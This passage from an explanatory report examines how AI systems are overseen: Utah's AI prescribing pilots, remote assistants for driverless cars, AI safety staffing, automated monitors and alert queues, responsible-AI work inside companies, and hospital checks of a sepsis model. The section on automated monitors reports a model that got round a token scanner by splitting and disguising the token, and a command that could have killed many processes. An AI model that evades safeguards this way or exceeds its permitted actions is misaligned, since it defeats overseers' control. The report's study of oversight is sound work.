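A pilot in Utah is an example of an organisation planning to review less over time. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using an AI system to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company runs for 12 months, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring, and requires it to have the expertise and money to use the technology responsibly.

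The company's schedule has three stages, according to Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
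| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The state also receives monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

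Gates like these are a good idea, but they involve too few patients to show much about rare harm. If a treatment seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no such harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean record in 100 patients is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a clean record in 500 with up to about 0.6%. If the AI's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm in 500 patients.

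The first stage shows even less about how safe the AI would be working alone. Two physicians approve each prescription, so a clean record is partly due to their review. Some harms may also take longer than four or eight weeks to appear.

The agreement target is easier to test, but 100 patients is still a small sample. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98%. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach the target by luck almost three times in ten, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would miss it nearly four times in ten. With 500 patients, the interval narrows to about 93% to 97%.

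Agreement also doesn't show that the AI is right, because physicians who see its prescription first may go along with it, as the studies of automation bias would predict. A simple percentage also counts a minor disagreement over the strength of a cream the same as a missed skin cancer.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the first hundred patients matter in addition to the more than 10,000 cases the company had tested beforehand. A test that large can measure agreement precisely but cannot show how patients respond to treatment.

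Most of the saving in physicians' time comes from the third stage. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a fault affects five of them. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and up to a month may pass before anyone reviews the sample. A physician also sees every escalation and side effect, which should catch more, but this depends on the AI recognising a difficult case or the patient reporting a problem.

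A fixed percentage is also an odd way to set a sample size. At 200 prescriptions a month, 10% is 20 cases, too few for Nolla to measure its overall error rate reliably, while at 20,000 it is 2,000 cases, more than Nolla would need. The physicians' time would be better used reviewing a minimum number of cases, with extra checks on unusual patients.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, starts with more review. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug. If so, this is better than a pooled total, which can hide a failure that affects only one kind of medicine.

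Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That 91% would have missed Nolla's 95% target. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

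Driverless-car companies save on staff in another way, by having cars signal for help when they encounter something confusing, such as an unusual road closure. Remote assistants in an operations centre respond, but most can only give advice, which the car's software may reject.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, and each hour of an assistant's time covered about 34 rides and 340 miles. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week.

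Most of these people are not overseers in the Dagstuhl sense. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its assistants do not passively watch vehicles for signs of trouble. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and go back into a pool. They mostly help the car do its job, so the ratio depends on how well the car detects that it needs help. The ratio may not apply to AI systems more generally, since a language model sends no such request when it invents a court case.

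The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars request help. Waymo says in its letter that requests grow more slowly than mileage and that its software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. But all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often assistants step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 people are plenty or barely enough. The senator's office also found no federal standards for the work. It cites a case where a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information, which suggests that the software does not always reject bad advice.

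Working hours vary a good deal. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour shifts for the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks. According to May Mobility's letter, released with Interiano's, the company's assistants get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which leaves just under seven hours of active work in a shift. Tesla's assistants typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat. The six hours assumed for reviewers in the worked example are therefore a little short by this industry's standards, though reading one case after another may be more tiring than waiting for a vehicle to need help.

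The companies' most useful idea for other kinds of AI is to plan for times when no assistant is free. Aurora designs its trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant answers. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if there are too few people to support them. The number of people on duty then limits how much the machines do, whereas in many offices the volume of machine output determines how little time each reviewer gets.

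### Counting safety staff at AI companies

It is hard to say how many people frontier developers have for this kind of work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of AI companies' staffing to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

An older, narrower count was much lower. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told *Fortune* that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work), down from about 30. The company has changed too much since then for the figure to describe it today.

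The figures are disputed largely because people disagree about whom to include. A narrow count includes only researchers who study whether advanced models might deceive people or escape control. A broader one adds security engineers, on-call responders, policy staff and abuse investigators. If included, the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in OpenAI's network would far outnumber the researchers in the narrow count, though few of these clinicians work on safety full time.

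Some jobs can't be clearly classified as safety work or other work. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Companies have a reason to count her as safety staff, which their critics have a reason to dispute. The share of staff working on safety also depends on whether it is measured against all employees, many of whom work in sales, or only research staff.

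Even an agreed headcount would be a weak measure of oversight, because it would include researchers who develop new training methods and don't monitor any system in use. More informative measures would be how many people are on call at 3 a.m., how many alerts each of them gets, and how long an alert waits for a response. A developer could publish those numbers without revealing much about its models.

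### Automated monitors in place of human reading

No plausible number of people could read everything frontier models do. Even the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts from Anthropic's search for break-ins would have taken one person about 350 years to read, at three minutes each.

Developers therefore use a series of filters, such as OpenAI's detectors and automated investigators, so that people see only the few cases that remain. The automated investigators examine the model's actions, any readable reasoning and the full sequence of events.

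Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies with the task. That is expensive at this scale, but a company can extend the monitoring to twice as many runs by buying more computing power, without recruiting and training twice as many reviewers. The danger is that a company under pressure to release a model faster may look for ways to trim such a visible expense.

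Monitors can also follow a run that is too long for a person to keep track of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together while its program was running. Someone approving one command at a time could easily have let each step through. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt a session.

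People still have to decide what the monitor should treat as a violation, test it with known cases, read some of what it lets through, and judge how serious its misses are. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, it judged every action the safeguards missed to be of low severity. Engineers could reasonably disagree about one of them, in which the model issued a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine if the command had not timed out.

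### The queue for human judgement

The case for automated monitors is strong where the alternative is tired people approving requests with little scrutiny. The classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Monitors also run at night, without the lapses in attention that people have after reviewing many requests.

Critics can reply that this approach only moves the bottleneck, because the cases that reach people are the hard ones, which take longer and need scarcer skills. If one flagged case in ten in the worked example needed half an hour with a specialist, the 115 escalated cases would occupy ten specialists a day, as many people as the first round of review. At ten times the volume, the organisation would need 96 specialists, and people who can investigate an AI agent's behaviour are much harder to hire than people who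 can check expense claims.

Deadlines, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes to issue an alert and 30 more to clear it, make this worse because alerts don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and handling times vary around an average. If that average is 30 minutes and one responder gets one alert an hour, alerts wait 30 minutes on average before she starts on them. At 1.8 alerts an hour, the average wait is four and a half hours, even though she is idle a tenth of the time. A team that has to respond within half an hour therefore needs people who often have nothing to do, and their jobs are an obvious target when a company wants to save money.

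OpenAI's rule that staff should pause anything they cannot clear in time is a sensible protection against overload. An overloaded team that follows it will stop too much work, but that is safer than letting alerts go unread. The rule also gives researchers whose runs keep stopping a reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI made the first version of its July monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. The company says it did this without weakening the safeguards, but its account includes no false-alarm or miss rates to support this.

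The July system avoids a central queue by sending each alert to the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This spreads the review work across everyone who uses the model. But users want their tasks finished, and may know less about security than the monitor's designers. If they approve alerts as readily as Claude Code's users approved permission requests, the monitor only adds another approval step.

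On balance, the monitors are worth having even if critics are right about the bottleneck, because catching 96 errors and struggling with the difficult ones is better than catching six. But a developer that adds monitors without adding people to respond to their alerts will find more problems than it can deal with. It should decide in advance how long an alert may wait and run fewer agents when alerts wait longer than that, much as Zoox takes cars off the road when its assistants are too busy.

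## What studies of responsible AI work inside companies have found

A company can hire enough people to find problems and still ignore what they find. Researchers have studied how this happens by talking to people who do *responsible AI work*, meaning company work on the fairness, safety, privacy and accountability of AI products. Much of this work happens before release, so it falls outside the Dagstuhl definition of oversight. But like many overseers, the people who do it have the difficult task of persuading someone else to change or delay a product.

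*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about how practitioners describe their companies than about what the companies do.

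### Who took part

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed a wider group of 267 practitioners. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist.

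Later studies focused on people whose job is to raise problems. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems to find their weaknesses, or who work closely with such testers.

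The interviewees in these studies all volunteered. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad press for bias, and warn that their interviewees may be unusually motivated. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, 21 of the 26 interviewees worked in the United States.

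It is hard to tell which way this selection distorts the results. Committed people may notice obstacles their colleagues would dismiss, which would make companies look worse than they are. But employees of the companies most hostile to criticism may be too afraid to talk, which would make companies look better than they are.

Interviews with volunteers can show that something happens and how it works. For example, a tester's credible account of a boss asking the team to go easy on a product establishes that such pressure exists. Researchers cannot tell from interviews how common the pressure is, even if most interviewees mention it, or whether it led to harm, because they usually hear one side of the story and have no access to the product.

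Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at one technology organisation in 2023. This let them observe developers who had little interest in responsible AI and would be unlikely to answer an invitation to discuss it. But the organisation was already trying to introduce responsible AI processes, so it may not be typical.

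### Decoupling and deception

*Decoupling* is a gap between the policy an organisation adopts and what its staff do every day. Ali and colleagues take the term from sociology and illustrate it with schools. A head teacher can introduce a new structure to improve teaching, but she is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

The term also covers a gap between means and ends, where staff follow a policy but it has little effect on the result it is supposed to produce. For example, a company may require a fairness review before every launch, and every team may complete it without any product ever changing. If teams skipped the review, the gap would instead be between policy and practice. Fictional human oversight, in which a reviewer signs off cases she cannot really judge, is another example of a gap between means and ends.

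Decoupling can occur without any intent to deceive, since an executive may sincerely approve a policy that never reaches the people who build products. This distinguishes it from what critics of AI companies call "ethics washing", in which a company knowingly gives the public a false or exaggerated account of its own work. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. The sample is tiny and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, but such ignorance would explain the managers' behaviour without any dishonesty.

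The two can look identical from outside, because in both cases the company publishes principles without changing its products. Telling them apart takes evidence of what executives knew and intended. For example, an engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because it expected regulators to go after the worst offender. This is a deliberate choice to do the minimum, but it is deception only if the company tells customers or regulators something different.

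### Incentives and promotion

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 11 of whom volunteered their own time to do responsible AI work outside their official jobs. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

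In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave fairness none. People interested in fairness were probably more likely to answer, so the true share of teams that took it seriously at the time may have been lower.

The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study said that product staff earned promotions by meeting launch deadlines and improving their team's numbers. An engineer who delays a launch to check for bias harms her own career to benefit users who will never know about it. One interviewee, who had started AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to report a serious problem just before a launch, with nothing to protect him.

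Some companies have changed their incentives since then. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which good documentation of model evaluations had become part of some practitioners' performance targets. Such targets should help the work continue when its advocates get busy, but they also reward people for writing documents whether or not anyone acts on them.

### Timing in the product cycle

Problems are easiest to fix early, but companies often look for them late. Eleven interviewees in Ren and colleagues' study described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. Finding a serious problem that late could make the team miss its deadline.

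One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. In another case, testers found a way to interrupt the core functions of weather prediction software, and managers ordered them to stop the attacks. Staffing made such pressure harder to resist. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

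Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that they had better experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea. One worker asked why teams still came to ethics review so late. A likely reason is that few companies required an earlier review, and a team that asks for one voluntarily risks delay.

Late checks also leave problems for users to find. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious fairness issues only after deployment. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2024 and 2025 describe more teams that consider bias when they first define a problem and choose their data. Earlier review is an improvement, but it cannot replace later testing, because many of a generative model's failures become visible only once the model has been built.

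### Ownership of problems

Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked alone on responsible AI. One interviewee said the usual reaction to a new concern was "Whose job is this?" Ali and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where some product teams tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, who didn't know the models well enough to fix them.

Frequent reorganisations make ownership even less clear. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. For people with little formal authority, a reorganisation can also undo months of building relationships with the teams they need to influence.

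Responsibility for a generative AI system is often split between companies. Deng and colleagues describe developers of general-purpose models who cannot see the user data held by the companies that build products on those models. The product companies know little about how the models were designed. Each side may therefore have only part of the information needed to diagnose a failure.

### Support from leadership

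In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners or researchers reported that companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Start-ups had particular trouble finding time and money for it. Researchers hear this complaint consistently, though many of them recruited similar people and asked similar questions.

A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. They also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A manager who never asks for a fairness check will see few fairness problems, and can sincerely report that there are none.

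Outside pressure can persuade reluctant executives to fund responsible AI work. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies used existing or expected regulation to argue for staff and money, and Deng and colleagues conclude that even the prospect of a law can lead companies to invest. If so, the EU may have weakened one of these practitioners' better arguments by postponing its human oversight requirements for companies.

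Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended giving people at many levels the power to veto an AI system. Few companies seem to have done this, and even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto.

### Metrics

Companies set goals in numbers such as revenue, clicks or monthly users, and the benefits of responsible AI work are hard to express that way. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that the burden was on his team to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong.

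In Holstein and colleagues' survey, only 23% of the roughly 70 respondents who answered a question about fairness metrics said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had any. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%. There was often no good answer, because the law set no standard and the right measure depended on the product.

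Tools for measuring fairness are now more common, and some people misuse them. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, still finds a need for agreed definitions of fairness and metrics that match them. Ethics workers can cite metrics to support their case in meetings, but product teams can also use them to end the discussion easily.

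### Reliance on personal persuasion

Responsible AI workers who lack authority, time or agreed measures have to rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", after the sociological term *institutional entrepreneur*, which means someone who builds support for a new way of doing things inside an existing institution. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results.

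Other studies found similar tactics. One interviewee in Rakova and colleagues' study sent screenshots of bad outputs to important colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) used interviews and workshops with people in a range of roles. It describes "bridging", in which practitioners help colleagues from different professions work together, and "piggybacking", in which they attach fairness work to a project the company already supports.

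These tactics can work, and an employee who needs a result this month has good reason to use them rather than wait for a better structure. But they make the outcome depend on personal relationships. Two products with the same fault may be treated differently because one team likes the ethics worker and the other finds her annoying, and if she leaves, the work may stop. Interviewees also told Ali and colleagues that people from marginalised backgrounds often felt the most pressure to speak up and took the greatest risks in doing so.

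Checklists could make the work depend less on individuals. The practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues thought a checklist could give individual advocates some backing, provided it fitted their team's routine and the company's culture supported it. In aviation, poorly fitted checklists caused problems. Airlines often adopted aircraft manufacturers' checklists without adapting them, and pilots skipped or merged items that seemed redundant. A series of crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study the problem.

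AI teams have since begun to adapt checklists to their own work. Deng and colleagues report that the practitioners in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, changed individual items and built them into existing tools and processes. These changes do not in themselves show that the products became fairer.

### What has changed since 2023

Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible AI work has become more professional. Studies before 2023 mostly describe improvised efforts by individuals, while later ones report specialised jobs, internal policies and regular fairness tests. Much of this comparison involves different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change could come from who took part. Vaast's evidence is more convincing because it comes from interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that their field had come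 to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is their impression and not a measure of what their employers did.

Over roughly the same period, several companies dissolved or sharply reduced their AI ethics and trust-and-safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 (*Building and Governing AI Systems*, 2026). Both trends can be real, since one company may hire specialists while another dismisses them. The layoffs also affect the evidence, because researchers who recruit current employees afterwards will mostly reach people whose jobs survived, and may get too positive a picture. Interviewing people who lost their jobs would be a useful check.

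Most of the reviewed studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI, and call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Some early results suggest the work is getting harder. User researchers and policy staff found generative systems more opaque than earlier ones, and teams struggled to define what counts as a fair output when a model can write almost anything.

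Newer studies have started to fill the gaps, including *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of how people who build AI agents reason about ethics. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), researchers interviewed professionals in a small, specialised field and described their employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms, to make them harder to identify. This protects the interviewees but makes it harder to tell which other organisations the findings apply to.

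### Do governance structures improve outcomes?

Most surveys do not test whether ethics committees, responsible AI officers or formal reviews make products safer, though companies often assume that they do. Testing this would require comparing outcomes such as the number and severity of harms. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), for example, scores organisations on their "maturity" and records which roles and structures they have. A high score means that a company reports a lot of governance, but does not by itself show that fewer people were harmed.

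Even a survey that measured harm could make ethics committees look effective when they aren't, because well-run companies may both set up committees and build safer products. Suppose there are 200 companies, half of them well run, and that in a given year 5% of the well-run companies and 20% of the badly run ones have a serious incident. If most of the well-run companies have an ethics committee and most of the others don't, the survey would find a lower incident rate at companies with committees, even if the committees had no effect.

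| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 80, with 4 incidents | 20, with 1 incident |
| Badly run companies | 20, with 4 incidents | 80, with 16 incidents |
| All companies | 8 incidents per 100 | 17 incidents per 100 |

A survey of these companies would find that those with committees had fewer than half as many incidents as those without, even though the committees did nothing to prevent them. Researchers could correct for this if they could measure how well run each company was, but that is hard to do with a questionnaire.

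A company with good monitoring may also wrongly appear more dangerous than another company because it discovers incidents the other would miss. Public records do not solve this problem. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analysed 1,123 incidents from a public database and cautions that they are only the failures that became visible. It also notes a lack of quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance.

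Surveys by consultancies and software vendors deserve even less weight. Their publishers often sell governance advice or tools, so they benefit from a finding that governance is good for business. They also tend to question executives, who are rating their own companies and may know little about daily practice.

Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Companies set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the underlying practices had not changed. If regulators check only that AI committees exist, companies could likewise satisfy them without changing their practices.

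A company could get much better evidence by experimenting on itself. If it had 40 product teams, it could introduce an early safety review in 20 of them, chosen at random, and in the other 20 six months later. Independent testers could count the serious problems left in each group's products at release. Because chance decided which teams went first, good management could not explain a consistent difference between the groups. Forty teams might be too few to detect a small effect, and staff in the two groups would talk to each other. Getting the company to promise in advance to publish the result would probably be even harder.

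## Oversight in hospitals and public agencies

A developer can test an AI system on thousands of cases before selling it, but rarely on the patients or benefit claimants its customers serve. The deployer therefore has to test the system on its own population, which is called *local validation*, and then watch for drift. It also has to listen to the people who work with the system and be able to switch it off without waiting for the vendor.

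Researchers know most about how US hospitals do these jobs, because hospitals have published their own tests and national surveys ask about them.

### What local checking found in a sepsis model

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

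Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged stays (about one in 38) involved a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

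Much of the gap between the two results came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients. A hospital that asks a vendor for accuracy figures therefore also needs to ask how the vendor defined the outcome being predicted.

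Results from one hospital may not hold in another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Epic's sepsis model from nine hospitals in one network, where the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

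Other models also fell short. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's tools and found that three models performed below the range Epic had reported. The end-of-life care model had the largest gap, scoring 0.76 against Epic's 0.89. But Epic's index for predicting which patients are about to deteriorate scored 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80, so vendors' claims are not always inflated.

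Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It beat the old model at all four, but its performance still varied.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
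| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The thresholds are the best argument for local validation. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and only a local check would have revealed this.

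The 60% figure overstates the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those cases were counted as missed, the model would catch about 42%. All four systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study can't show how it performs in a hospital that uses it as delivered. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

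### Drift, complaints and a local stop

The University of Michigan also paused the sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. Its hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the nurses were right about the volume of alerts. They compared patient and alert numbers three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, up from 953 a day to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

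This may not have been drift, strictly speaking. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the researchers did not measure how many alerts were correct. But staff had to deal with the extra alerts, correct or not, when they had little attention to spare. The nurses noticed the problem while it was happening, whereas the 24-hospital analysis did not appear until November 2021. A hospital with no way for staff to report such problems would have had to wait for someone to analyse the data.

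Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals but usually can't see that an AI tool was involved. Some health systems therefore have an AI specialist review any safety report in which a tool might have played a part. The paper also suggests a simple button for staff to mark odd outputs, and a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool with the name of the person accountable for it. Staff need the inventory because they can't report or switch off a tool they don't know is there.

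### How many hospitals check their models

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (*Health Affairs*, 2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. They found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

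The figures have since improved. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares the same survey with the next year's. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Among those hospitals, the share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch.

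The hospitals reported these answers themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of those surveyed replied in 2024. Of the respondents, 15% could not say whether their hospital had checked any model for accuracy, and 21% could not say whether it had checked for bias. The survey had asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tests the models, any test results are unlikely to reach staff on the wards.

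A hospital could also answer yes on the survey if the model had been tested on data from elsewhere in its health system, such as a sister hospital, even though the old sepsis model's results varied widely within a single network.

Use has grown quickly since then. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025. Generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and discharge summaries, was in use at 77%, and predictive AI at 69%. The 2025 survey included tools outside the record system, which earlier surveys had left out. The share of hospitals using generative AI built into the record system roughly doubled in a year, from 32% to 61%.

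Local validation is harder for these newer tools. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but only someone who knows what was said during the visit can check a visit note. Much of the checking therefore falls to the clinician who signs the note, and it has all the weaknesses of human review.

### The divide between rich and poor hospitals

Hospitals that belong to a larger system are far more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, by 86% to 37% in 2024. They are also more likely to check it. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, Chang and colleagues found these differences in the share that checked all or most of their models:

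| | Independent hospitals | Members of a hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 44% | 66% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 41% | 76% |
| Bias, 2024 | 31% | 62% |
| Monitoring after launch, 2024 | 38% | 62% |

The gap in accuracy checks between system members and independent hospitals widened in a year because only the system members improved. Nong and colleagues had already found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that built their own models. Hospitals that build their own models presumably employ data scientists, while a hospital that gets its models from its record vendor may have nobody who could run the test. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the researchers suggested for skipping evaluation, including cost, a lack of financial incentives and a belief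 that nobody requires it.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely, so money would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 people a year and 3% of them, or 60, develop sepsis. If a model catches 36 of these cases, its measured detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 71%. After a year, the hospital could not tell a mediocre model from a fairly good one, and it would have far too few cases to compare the model's performance between men and women or across ethnic groups. Small hospitals would do better to pool their results with similar hospitals, or to have a regional body test models for them.

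### How a hospital AI committee works

Most hospitals that use predictive AI make several groups responsible for evaluating it. In the 2024 survey, 66% named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff.

*Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes one such committee, in the radiology department of a large UK teaching hospital. Its members include

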